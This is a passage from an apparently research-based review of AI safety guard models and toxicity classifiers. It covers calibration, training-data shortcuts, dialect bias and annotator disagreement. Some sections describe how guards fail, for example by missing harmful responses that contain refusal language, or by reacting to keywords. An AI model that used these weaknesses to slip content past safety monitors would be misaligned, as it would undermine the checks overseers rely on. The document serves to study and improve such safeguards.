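Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have larger errors than the older Llama Guard 3, and the researchers' own model has the smallest. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard also have lower errors here than in the earlier study, even though the models are the same, because the mix of benchmarks differs. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports errors of 23% to 29% for versions of Llama Guard 3 on a single benchmark, BeaverTails, even after extra training had considerably reduced the error. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports 4.3% for the researchers' own guard, ResponseGuard, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A guard can therefore be well calibrated on a benchmark, but an operator cannot assume that a particular guard is.

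A classifier can have a low calibration error even if nearly all its flags in real traffic are wrong. In the earlier example of a million texts, 10,089 are flagged, and only 0.9% of those are harmful. If the classifier gave each flagged text a score of 0.95, the gap in that bin would be about 94 percentage points. But the bin holds only 1% of all texts, so it would add less than one percentage point to the overall error. A classifier that gave every text a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated on this traffic but would catch no harmful texts.

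### What Bayesian methods add

Monte Carlo dropout approximates strictly Bayesian methods with less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same text through the network perhaps 50 times, and measure how much the scores vary. An ensemble similarly measures how much scores vary across several separately trained networks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses either method to attach a variance to each risk that a robot's control system predicts.

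The variance can distinguish two texts with the same average score of 0.5. If the scores for one text all fall between 0.48 and 0.52, the model has probably seen many similar texts with mixed labels, and more data of the same kind would not help. If the scores for the other range from 0.1 to 0.9, that text is probably unlike anything in the training data, and new examples could improve the estimate.

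Neither method can reveal that the labels measure the wrong thing. In the training set from the naive Bayes example, 30 of the 39 texts with "poison" carry the harmful label. A Bayesian who started with all rates equally likely would estimate the rate of harmful labels among such texts at 76%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. With 100 times as much data in the same proportions, the estimate would be 77% and the standard deviation 0.7 points. If only 0.5% of the people who write such texts mean harm, the second estimate is far more precise but just as wrong about intent. The networks in an ensemble would also agree with one another, because they all learned from the same labels.

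Uncertainty estimates are most useful for deciding which cases to pass on. When ResponseGuard handed over the half of its cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a similar policy on three benchmarks whose formats were not in the guard's training data. With a training method that penalises poorly calibrated confidence, the guard decided 73% to 78% of cases by itself. Without that method, it also scored well on the cases it kept, but only because it kept far fewer, which would leave more work for human reviewers or a stronger model. A text with a consistently wrong label may never reach those reviewers, because the guard is confident about it. If the rat poison question does reach a reviewer, they can correct a misreading of the policy, but they need more than the message to know who sent it and why.

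## What audits of training data found

When a guard model confidently flags a harmless question, a reviewer cannot tell from that one case whether the model made an isolated error or learned a bad pattern. Researchers look for such patterns by auditing the training data. They count how often a feature, usually a word, occurs under each label, then test whether the predictions of a classifier trained on the data reflect those counts.

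A common way to count is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often texts with a given word carry a label with how often all texts do:

PMI = log (share of texts with the word that carry the label ÷ share of all texts that carry the label)

In the naive Bayes example, 10% of the 1,000 texts are labeled harmful, compared with 77% of the 39 texts that contain "poison". The PMI between "poison" and the harmful label is therefore 2.04, using natural logarithms. A word equally common under both labels has a PMI of zero, and "symptoms", which occurs mostly in harmless texts, has a PMI of −0.64.

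PMI overrates rare words. A misspelling that occurs in three texts, all with the harmful label, has a PMI of 2.30 and outranks "poison", although a word that rare is of little use to a classifier. Some auditors therefore multiply the PMI by the share of all texts that both contain the word and carry the label. The result, called local mutual information, is 0.061 for "poison" and 0.007 for the misspelling.

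As Eisenstein argued, an auditor cannot identify a shortcut from such statistics alone. The auditor has to notice that a word like "football" should not be near the top of the list, and can then run the classifier on ordinary texts about football to see how many it flags.

The best-known audits, from 2018 to 2021, examined collections of tweets and comments. The classifiers they tested were much simpler than today's guard models, so their figures don't describe current models. Audits of guard-model data followed in 2025 and 2026.

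### Keyword searches

Founta and colleagues, who built a large Twitter dataset in 2018, estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Dataset builders therefore search for abuse, and their search methods affect what else ends up in the data. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six public datasets. The builders of three had started with a fairly random sample and added posts that were likely to be abusive, while the builders of the other three had chosen topics or search terms from the outset.

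The most widely used of the six was a collection of tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. It contains many tweets about women as football commentators, a topic that attracted sexist remarks. Wiegand and colleagues ranked its words by PMI with the abusive label, and the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta dataset, which is closer to a random sample, the top ten were all swear words, insults or slurs.

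The other two topic-based collections had similar oddities. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the words most predictive of abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In the other, common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were correlated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and tested it on 500 new tweets, chosen at random from those that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so at most about 7% of the flags were correct. They also removed 25 topic words, a tiny part of the vocabulary, from the original dataset. The classifier's F1 score on that dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7, which suggests that it had succeeded partly by recognising the topic.

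Testing a classifier on data that other people collected is a more general check, because shortcuts specific to one dataset should stop working on the others. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Each F1 score in the table is the average of the scores for abusive and non-abusive posts, and the last column gives the mean of the five tests on other datasets.

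| Training data | How the builders found abuse | F1 on the same dataset | Mean F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | Random sample plus additions | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Random sample plus additions | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (various sources) | Random sample plus additions | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | Chosen topics or terms | 80.5 | 58.4 |
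| Warner (various sources) | Chosen topics or terms | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Chosen topics or terms | 70.4 | 62.6 |

All six classifiers did worse on outside data, and the one trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets lost the most, 22 points. The Kaggle and Founta classifiers each scored about 85 on the other's dataset, even though one learned from Wikipedia comments and the other from tweets. Sampling is probably not the only reason for the losses. The datasets come from different platforms and their builders defined abuse differently, so even a classifier without shortcuts would lose some points. The football test is more direct evidence of a shortcut because it shows the classifier reacting to a particular topic.

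Search terms also affect which kinds of harmful text a dataset contains. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets that separate abusive posts from offensive ones, and finds that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the smaller its abusive class was relative to its offensive one. The dataset that relied on keywords most was a 2017 collection by Davidson and colleagues, who searched Twitter for terms from a public list of hate speech. Annotators marked 19,190 tweets as offensive and only 1,430 as hate speech. If builders merge those two classes into a single "harmful" label, a classifier trained on the merged data learns mostly about rude language.

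### A few prolific authors

A second flaw in the Waseem and Hovy dataset is that one account wrote 1,915 of its racist tweets, about 99% of them, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well on this dataset by recognising three authors' style and favourite subjects. Wiegand and colleagues point to two published systems that used information about the author as an extra input, an idea their developers had tested only on this dataset, where knowing the author is nearly enough to tell whether a tweet is racist.

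Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, questioned the very high scores researchers were reporting for hate speech detection. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test texts, so a prolific author's texts appear in both sets and the test partly measures whether the classifier recognises that author. Arango and colleagues put all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. They also capped each user at 250 tweets per class, which would keep about 13% of the racist tweets from the most prolific account, and added hateful tweets from the 2017 Davidson dataset to include more authors.

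The same problem can arise when an operator takes harmful examples from banned accounts. If a few persistent offenders wrote most of the messages, the classifier may learn their spelling, hobbies and posting times. Splitting the training and test data by account would at least let the operator detect this.

### Identity words

People who attack a group usually name it, so words for minorities are common in abusive text. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that annotators had rated for toxicity. Words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in the toxic comments, often because writers used them as insults. Perspective API, trained on such comments, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

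Dixon and colleagues tested their classifiers on artificial sentences built around a list of identity words, to compare the results for different groups' words. They added harmless examples containing the over-represented words to better balance the training data. They report that this reduced the bias without making the classifier worse overall.

In the Warner collection, one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" (about 205) occur in abusive posts, though only 14.3% of all posts are abusive. To bring that share down to 14.3%, the builders would have to add about 1,180 harmless posts that mention the word, roughly a third of the dataset's size.

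The examples are easy to find, since most ordinary writing about a minority is harmless. The remedy also lets the classifier keep using the word, but it only helps with words that somebody has thought to list. Someone auditing for identity words would not have listed "announcer", and Wiegand and colleagues argue that sampling introduces most such associations.

### Dialect

A classifier can also penalise a way of speaking. Most of the research on this concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective API. The service gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE and is not an insult.

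Tweets have no dialect labels, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a model that Blodgett and colleagues had published in 2016. Blodgett and colleagues trained it on about 60 million tweets with known locations, using census figures to link the locations to racial groups. The model learned which words are associated with each group and can estimate the probability that a new tweet is in African American English.

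In the 2017 Davidson dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech", so annotators tended to treat AAE as rude but not hateful. In the Founta dataset, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive", the Davidson classifier gave that label to 46.3% of those in AAE but only 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety that the dialect model associates with white users. For "abusive" in the Founta data, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy hid this disparity. On the Davidson data, it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), because so many AAE tweets were labelled "offensive" that a classifier could be right about most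 of them by always predicting that label.

The 46.3% figure is less reliable than the one from the Founta data. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that annotators gave one of the two toxic labels to 98% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset, compared with 80% of those in standard English. They considered only about 100 AAE tweets harmless. The "false" flags also include tweets that annotators labelled as hate speech and the classifier labelled as merely offensive.

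Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on two other collections of tweets. They inferred the dialect of the tweets in one collection. The other came from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The table gives the average probability that each classifier assigned to its main toxic label.

| Classifier and label | AAE / white-aligned English (inferred) | African American / white authors (self-reported) |
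|---|---|---|
| Davidson data, "offensive" | 38.7% / 18.5% | 20.0% / 13.5% |
| Founta data, "abusive" | 24.6% / 11.4% | 10.8% / 7.4% |

The ratio is slightly above 2 for inferred dialect and about 1.5 for self-reported race. If the classifiers react to dialect, the gap by race should be smaller, since many African Americans write some or all of their tweets in other varieties of English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar test on five datasets, including the 2017 dataset that Davidson helped build. They used the same dialect model to select 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and compared how often it applied its negative labels to each group's tweets.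 A ratio of 2 in the table means the classifier applied the label twice as often to the AAE group's tweets. The last two columns compare only tweets that contain the same word.

| Dataset and label | All tweets | Tweets with a reclaimed racial slur | Tweets with a common sexist insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Founta, hate speech | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
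| Founta, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

Most of the gaps shrink when the comparison is limited to tweets containing the same word, so a few words account for much of the disparity. One is a slur, in a spelling that African Americans typically use innocuously. It occurs in 2.25% of the African American English (AAE) group's tweets and 0.15% of the other group's. Two of the top ten words in the Founta dataset are forms of this slur. Wiegand and colleagues had taken the top-ten list as a sign that the dataset was sound because its words are abusive, but those two words are not abusive for many AAE speakers.

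Other features must matter as well, since several gaps remain and one grows. Among tweets with the sexist insult, the Founta classifier classified 7.4% of the AAE group's tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the other group's. Having feminist and anti-racist activists label the data did not solve the problem either. The classifier trained on their labels, the last dataset in the table, still classified AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as the other group's.

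Davidson and colleagues suspect that part of the bias came from the search terms. They built their 2017 dataset by searching Twitter for a long list of hate terms, but some terms used by speakers of African American English (AAE) were far more frequent than the rest, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. Annotators then marked most of these tweets as offensive.

### Objections to the dialect studies

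The method may be partly circular, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The dialect model recognises AAE by its vocabulary, which includes some words that annotators tend to rate as toxic, so tweets containing those words are more likely to be both classified as AAE and rated toxic. The results for self-reported race avoid this problem and still show a ratio of about 1.5.

The tweets may also differ in how often they are actually abusive. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms for profane speech. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that its researchers knew of no dataset labeled for both toxicity and AAE, so they treated every tweet in an AAE collection as harmless, on the grounds that hate speech is rare.

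Sap and colleagues had paid workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, telling some the likely dialect, some the writer's likely race, and others neither. Workers told neither said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings, compared with 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the writer's race. Since the tweets were the same, part of the "offensive" label came from what raters assumed about the writer. It is harder to say which ratings were better, because workers who knew that race was at issue may have tried not to seem prejudiced.

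In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted the Founta tweets into topics and checked how each topic was associated with African American English (AAE) and with abuse labels. The vast majority of topics had no association with AAE, but a few were both strongly associated with it and disproportionately labelled abusive. Developers who want to correct the labels could start with those topics.

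A later audit, *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024), compared six well-known tools for rating toxicity or sentiment on posts from YouTube and Twitter and on two collections of spoken interviews. Most, but not all, of the tools were biased against African American English (AAE) expressions even after controls for grammar, vocabulary and meaning. An operator can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a different tool.

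### How little automatic debiasing removed

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train a fair classifier on biased labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried two approaches on 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset.

The first approach trains the main classifier alongside a helper model that is given only the suspect feature, such as the probability that a tweet is in African American English. Because the helper already supplies whatever that feature can predict, the main classifier benefits more from learning other features. The researchers discard the helper after training. The second approach removes training examples that a model classifies too easily, on the theory that it can solve them by a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data.

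For comparison, the researchers also corrected some of the labels. They had GPT-3, a language model, rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) as white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that had been labeled toxic, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of these changes by hand and on average agreed with 84% of them.

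| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Ratio of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Helper model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Keeping the hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

The helper model made almost no difference. Keeping the hardest examples reduced false flags on AAE but widened the relative gap between Black and white authors. Correcting an eighth of the toxic AAE labels helped more than either, reducing false flags by about a quarter, but Black authors still received 1.5 times as many flags as white authors. Zhou and colleagues present the relabelling only as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, because it relied on GPT-3, which had probably seen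 little AAE and can add toxic language.

The helper method worked better for swear words, reducing the share of harmless tweets with swearing that the classifier flagged from 64.7% to 43.7%. But the classifier's overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. Some of that drop may not be real, because the test labels contain the same annotators' mistakes as the training labels.

### Keywords in guard-model data

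Guard models learn largely from synthetic prompts, and the language models that write those prompts also repeat certain patterns. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) audited the training data of several guards, including WildGuard. They ranked words and punctuation by local mutual information with each label. In WildGuard's data, the five items most strongly associated with "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while "Write", "Create" and "Generate" were among those associated with "harmful". Safe prompts in this dataset tend to be questions and harmful prompts tend to be commands, although either form can be harmful or harmless.

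To test whether the guards had learned this association, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless prompts from 1 to 100 of the harm-associated words, chosen at random. WildGuard and a second guard, NemoGuard, rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew. They rejected fewer prompts made of random words, so the vocabulary was affecting the verdict. However, these prompts do not resemble real traffic, and it is debatable whether a guard should reject a meaningless list of suspicious words.

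The researchers also measured how the keywords are distributed in six benchmarks and how WildGuard performed on each. In the average safe prompt in WildGuard's training data, safe-associated keywords make up 33.0% of the words and harmful-associated ones 16.5%. In most of the benchmarks, harmful-associated keywords make up the larger share.

| Benchmark | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harmful-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision | WildGuard's recall |
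|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |

Precision is highest on XSTest, the benchmark whose safe prompts most resemble the training data, and much lower on four of the other five. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the shift in keywords causes the wrongful rejections, but the table only partly supports this. WildGuard's precision is far higher on JailbreakBench than on OR-Bench, even though JailbreakBench's safe prompts have fewer safe-associated words. The benchmarks also differ in their definitions of harm, the difficulty of their safe prompts and the share of their prompts that is harmful, and that share directly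 affects precision.

XSTest also provides evidence against a purely keyword-based explanation. Its harmful prompts have nearly the same mix of keywords as its safe ones, with 36.2% safe-associated words and 13.5% harmful-associated ones. A guard that relied on these keywords alone would pass most of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard catches 91.5% of them. WildGuard must therefore use other information, at least on prompts this short and clear.

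A further experiment tried to subtract the keywords' influence. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so WildGuard's output for the shuffled version is an estimate of what the vocabulary contributes. Tasawong and colleagues subtracted a share of that output from the output for the original prompt:

adjusted output = output for the prompt − α × λ × output for the shuffled prompt

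Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ is larger for prompts with more keywords of the type being corrected. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best average F1 at any strength was 80.8, only 1.2 points above the unmodified guard's. The keywords had helped WildGuard catch harmful prompts as well as causing false alarms, so removing their influence mostly exchanged false alarms for missed harmful prompts, or the reverse.

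### Refusals in guard-model data

Guards that screen a chatbot's answers are trained on pairs of prompts and responses. Builders often get the harmless responses from language models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful responses from models without it. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, measured the resulting pattern by counting responses to harmful prompts in two widely used datasets. These are WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, and GR-Train, the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning.

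| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". Feng and colleagues counted only examples whose written reasoning agreed with the label, so the full data may contain a few more exceptions. Most of these labels are probably correct, because a response that only refuses does no harm. But a response can contain a refusal and still give dangerous information, and the datasets have almost no examples from which a guard could learn that.

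Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on these datasets were more likely to miss harmful content when the response also contained refusal language. Two guards trained on Aegis2, or on a dataset derived from it, were much less prone to this error. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation.

It is unclear why those additions would help, since they include no harmful responses that contain a refusal. They may weaken the association between not refusing and being harmful. In WildGuardMix, 78% of the responses that do not refuse are harmful, so the presence or absence of a refusal nearly determines the label. Adding 5,200 harmless responses that do not refuse would lower that share to 53%, and a guard would have to use other parts of the response to label it correctly. The comparison is not a controlled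 experiment, because the Aegis2 guards also differ from the others in their underlying models and training methods, and any of these differences could contribute.

### From association to reliance

An audit of training data can establish that an association was available to learn, but not that a model learned it or how heavily the model relies on it. Feng and colleagues found the refusal error more often in the small version of GuardReasoner than in the large one, although both were trained on GR-Train with its 114 exceptions. They also reduced the error in seven guards by switching off selected internal components, without changing the training data.

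Zhou and colleagues found a case in which a stronger correlation in the training data led to fewer false positives, not more as would be expected. When they kept only the easiest third of the Founta tweets, the correlation between neutral mentions of minorities and the toxic label rose from 0.04 to 0.08. But when the classifier was trained on that third, the share of harmless tweets with these mentions that it flagged fell from 10.2% to 5.9%. Its overall accuracy on tweets with these mentions also fell, so the drop in false positives does not mean that it classified them better.

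An audit that finds no misleading correlations in a guard model's training data does not show that the model is free of them. Guard models start out as general language models, which have already learned associations from vast amounts of other text, and an audit of the harm labels alone would miss those associations. For many guards, auditors cannot see even the labels. The training data of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is not public, so Feng and colleagues could find the refusal error in both only by testing the models. To measure how far a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change that feature while keeping the rest of the text the same, or retrain the model on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

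## What studies of annotators found

An audit counts which words go with which labels but does not test the labels themselves. In the rat poison example, annotators marked the question as harmful 70% of the time. That could mean every annotator was unsure, or that 70% were sure it was harmful and 30% were sure it was not. The figure might also change if the builders hired different annotators. To find out, researchers collect many ratings of the same text and record who gave them.

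### How several ratings become one label

Most builders collect three to five ratings per text and reduce them to one label. A majority vote keeps the most common answer, while a mean gives the share of raters who answered "harmful". A threshold rule labels a text harmful once that share reaches a set level, which a cautious builder might put at one in three.

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same joke, and 20% of group A and 70% of group B find it harmful. The pooled label depends on how many raters come from each group. The last column shows how often a majority of three raters, picked at random from the pool, would call the joke harmful.

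| Raters from A / B | Share who say "harmful" | Majority label | Chance of "harmful" with three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 30% | Harmless | 22% |
| 50 / 50 | 45% | Harmless | 43% |
| 20 / 80 | 60% | Harmful | 65% |

The majority label changes once group B supplies more than 60% of the raters. The mean changes more gradually, but a mean of 45% can result either from two groups disagreeing or from everyone being equally unsure.

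The rule also affects what a harm score means. With a large, balanced pool, a classifier trained on majority labels scores such jokes near 0, while one trained on means scores them at 0.45. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, points out that the usual calibration measure compares scores with majority labels, so it penalises the second classifier.

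### Which raters find which posts toxic

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

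The table gives the correlation between each belief and a participant's average rating of each kind of post. A dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Participant's belief | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
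| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Scores on the racist beliefs scale accounted for about a third of the variation in average racism ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. Because each average covers five posts, the scores would predict a single rating less well. Conservative participants were more lenient than liberal ones about the anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing.

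Ratings differed less by participants' race than by their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5 and white participants rated it at 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings of the AAE posts did not differ significantly, so hiring more Black raters might not correct the dialect bias that audits have found. However, only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

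In a second study, closer to ordinary dataset building, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservative raters rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. This effect was clearer than in the first study, possibly because some of these posts also contained swearing or a reclaimed slur.

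Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings of anti-Black posts with scores from Perspective API. The API's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings from people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

These participants all gave their own opinions and had no policy to apply. Labels from annotators with a written policy may vary less, although audits found dialect bias even in datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions.

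### Ratings of chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the smaller set, 123 raters in the United States, recruited across age and ethnic groups, each judged all 350 conversations. The larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. Some of the replies are mild, such as one that *SimBench* (2025) reprints: "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

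In the smaller set, raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would therefore rate about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe. About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In-house safety experts also labelled these 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of the conversations, while the experts chose "safe" and the majority "unsafe" in 4%. A guard trained on the experts' labels would therefore learn a much stricter standard than one trained on the majority's. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they should know what the policy means, but they do not represent the public.

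In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They fitted a short list of readable rules to each rater's answers in the smaller set and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could correct that mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not clearly cover either case, so someone would have to decide what it should require.

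In one conversation the researchers studied, the chatbot responded kindly to a user who claimed that the Earth is flat, then changed the subject. Millennials tended to rate this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Rules fitted to the majority labels were closest to the rules fitted to the labels of the largest groups, such as women and white raters.

Some of these differences may reflect careless work. Oesterling and colleagues report using ratings from all 123 people, but Aroyo and colleagues had excluded 19 of them for reasons such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates effects for combinations of rater characteristics, and for one rare combination the plausible values run from −3.2 to 3.3, which is too wide a range to tell whether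 those raters are stricter or more lenient than others.

### Ratings of prompts

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

Raters' characteristics, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of characteristics. Features of the prompts, such as a link to crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%.

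But individuals differed in ways that these characteristics did not capture. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict people's ratings of 50 prompts after showing it ratings of the other 100. Its predictions were off by 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it saw the average ratings, and by 0.196 when it saw the person's own ratings. People therefore seem to have fairly consistent standards that their age, education and politics mostly don't predict. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since a person who rates everything high is easy to predict from their own ratings.

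WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts had an error of 0.403, slightly worse than the 0.386 for random guesses. Its probabilities had a slightly lower error, 0.364. The test is hard for any guard that gives only two answers, because many of the prompts are borderline.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) introduces AIMS, a dataset of prompts that annotators rated as harmful or harmless and for which they stated the writer's apparent intent. A strong guard model had misclassified many of the prompts. For 225 prompts in the dataset, the researchers compared harm ratings from two or more people and found a kappa of 0.55. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If half of all ratings were "harmful", a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two raters agreed about 78% of the time. Although agreement was only moderate, a classifier trained on the pooled human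 labels performed better than one trained the same way on the original WildGuardMix labels.

### Language models as annotators

Builders who use language models as annotators also get different labels from different models. Oesterling and colleagues had two OpenAI models and three from Alibaba's Qwen series label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both came from the same company. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in BeaverTails could change if different people relabelled it. They extrapolated from models to people, based on earlier findings that people disagree more than models do.

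It is harder to tell whose standards a model applies. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1's predictions had an error of 0.263 without any examples, which fell only to 0.254 after the model saw 100 average ratings. The model may already have been close to the average American rater, whose view fits many individuals poorly. *SimBench* uses the larger DICES set to test whether models can reproduce the answers of particular groups, defined by country, age, gender and education. A builder whose model could do this would still have to choose which group's answers to use.

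A builder who labels data with a single model sees no disagreement in the labels and therefore cannot tell from them that other annotators would have answered differently. Taking a vote among several models, as the Qwen Team did, helps only if the models have different biases.

### Estimating one true label

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable raters, without needing any correct answers to start from. It assumes that each text has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, one for missing harmful texts and one for flagging harmless ones. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) also identifies a key assumption of independence: among texts with the same true label, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. The procedure has four steps:

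1. Make a first guess at each text's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
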